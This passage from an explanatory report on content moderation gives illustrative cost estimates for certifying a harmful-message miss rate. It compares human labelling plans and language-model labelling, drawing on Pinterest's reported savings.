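In ordinary traffic with a 1% base rate of harmful messages, an increase of 16.5 points in the false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 1,600 more messages per 10,000, or 16 for each harmful one. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because Pinterest's test set deliberately includes difficult cases. The models tested also date from 2025, and Tian and colleagues say that their production systems combine several models.

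When a policy changes, Pinterest's experts relabel the whole test set under the new rules. The company can then see which kinds of content received different labels, and test every labeller against the new labels before using it.

Pinterest reports its savings as ratios. According to Dobi and colleagues, the language model cut the cost per 1,000 labels by about 95% and the overall operating cost by a factor of more than 10. Tian and colleagues report a factor of more than 30, but relative to three reviewers per item, which is about a tenfold saving over one reviewer if each costs the same. Even with these savings, Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026) consider it too slow and expensive to label new samples for every product version Pinterest tests (*Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*).

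Machine labelling also spares people from seeing harmful material. Dobi and colleagues say that Pinterest reserves human review for trained professionals with "established wellness safeguards". An operator who relies on human raters has to pay for such safeguards over many more hours of review.

### A budget for the running example

An operator needs a price for human work to convert Pinterest's ratios into dollars. The prices in the next table are illustrative assumptions that the operator should replace with real quotes. At these prices, a direct label costs about 31 cents, close to the 36 cents that Yan and colleagues paid crowdworkers for each passage comparison.

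The table prices four ways of collecting judgements for a 5% miss-rate target at 95% confidence:

| | Random direct labels | Stratified labels | Item comparisons | Panel comparing operating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of harm | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Judgements per round | 5,900 labels | 4,750 labels | 12,400 comparisons and 14 labels | 300 (20 people, 15 questions each) |
| Raters per judgement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
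| Rater errors | none | none | none | none |
| Minutes per judgement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 (labels 0.5) | 5 |
| Paid hours | 49 | 40 | 145 | 25 |
| Pay and fees per hour | $30 | $30 | $30 | $60 |
| Extra for breaks and counselling | 25% | 25% | 25% | none |
| Training, checking and preparation | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $500 |
| **Cost per round** | **$3,340** | **$2,980** | **$6,930** | **$2,000** |
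| Rounds per year | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Cost per year** | **$13,400** | **$11,900** | **$27,700** | **$8,000** |
| Certifies the miss rate? | Yes | Only if the operator knows how much harm has low scores | Yes | No |

The stratified plan covers only the lower-scoring 95% of traffic and assumes, as before, that the other 5% contains exactly 90% of the harm. It saves $360 a round, which is too little to justify relying on a figure that the operator would normally have to estimate.

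Removing that assumption makes stratified labelling more expensive than random labelling. One simple method is to label 1,000 messages from the top band to establish how many harmful messages it contains, then label enough of the rest to limit the misses. If the operator allows a 1% risk of error in the first step and 4% in the second, this takes about 8,600 labels and costs $4,200 a round.

Item comparisons can support the same certificate if raters make no errors, but they cost about twice as much as random labels. This estimate assumes 0.7 minutes per comparison, based on the ratio Hui and Berberich measured between the time taken to compare web pages and the time taken to grade them. Comparisons would match the price of random labels if raters made each one in about 14 seconds.

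The panel is the cheapest plan and the only one in which nobody reads harmful messages. It still needs error counts from direct labels, and a yearly panel plus four rounds of random labels would cost $15,400. With only 59 harmful examples, however, every certified threshold would have no misses in the sample, so the panel members should prefer the highest one. Collecting 200 harmful examples would give them a real choice of thresholds, at about $7,750 a round, not including the panel.

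### Which assumption changes the total most

The next table varies the plan that uses random direct labels. "Imperfect raters" recognise 90% of harmful messages and 98% of harmless ones, as in the earlier examples, and an expert judgement costs five times as much as an ordinary one:

| Change | Cost per year | Compared with the original plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | $13,400 | 1.0 |
| Imperfect raters, with an expert checking flagged messages | $15,400 | 1.15 |
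| Imperfect raters, three for every message | $28,800 | 2.2 |
| An expert reads every message | $42,900 | 3.2 |
| One round a year | $3,300 | 0.25 |
| One round a month | $40,100 | 3.0 |
| One round a week | $173,900 | 13 |

Recalibration frequency has the largest effect on cost. Moving from yearly to weekly rounds multiplies the cost by 52, while dealing with ordinary rater errors can add as little as 15%. A tenfold fall in the base rate would raise the yearly cost to about $79,800, less than half the cost of weekly rounds.

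Rater error affects the certificate more than the budget, because ignoring it adds no cost but gives the operator the wrong threshold. The expert check removes false "harmful" labels at little cost but doesn't recover the harmful messages that raters miss. Using three raters per message recovers most of them, at nearly twice the cost, but leaves a few false labels.

The comparison plan is much more sensitive to error. If 10% of comparisons were wrong, hundreds of harmless messages could end up on the harmful side. Collecting three answers to each comparison would raise the cost to about $17,800 a round, and the majority answer would still be wrong 2.8% of the time.

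At these prices, the earlier recalibration schedule, which allowed for the share of harmful traffic shifting by up to 1 percentage point a month, costs $45,800 a year with monthly rounds, $27,600 with rounds every two months, $24,600 with quarterly rounds and $32,500 with rounds every four months. Label costs alone are almost the same for two-month and three-month intervals, but each round also costs $1,500 for training and checking, so quarterly rounds are cheaper.

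Machine labels would change these figures most for an operator who measures harm every day. At 31 cents each, human labels for Pinterest's largest daily sample of 100,000 would cost about $31,000 a day, and a 95% reduction would cut that to about $1,600. In the running example, the same discount would lower the price of 5,900 labels from $1,840 to about $90. The $1,500 for training and checking would remain and probably grow, because people would still have to search for harmful messages that the language model misses.
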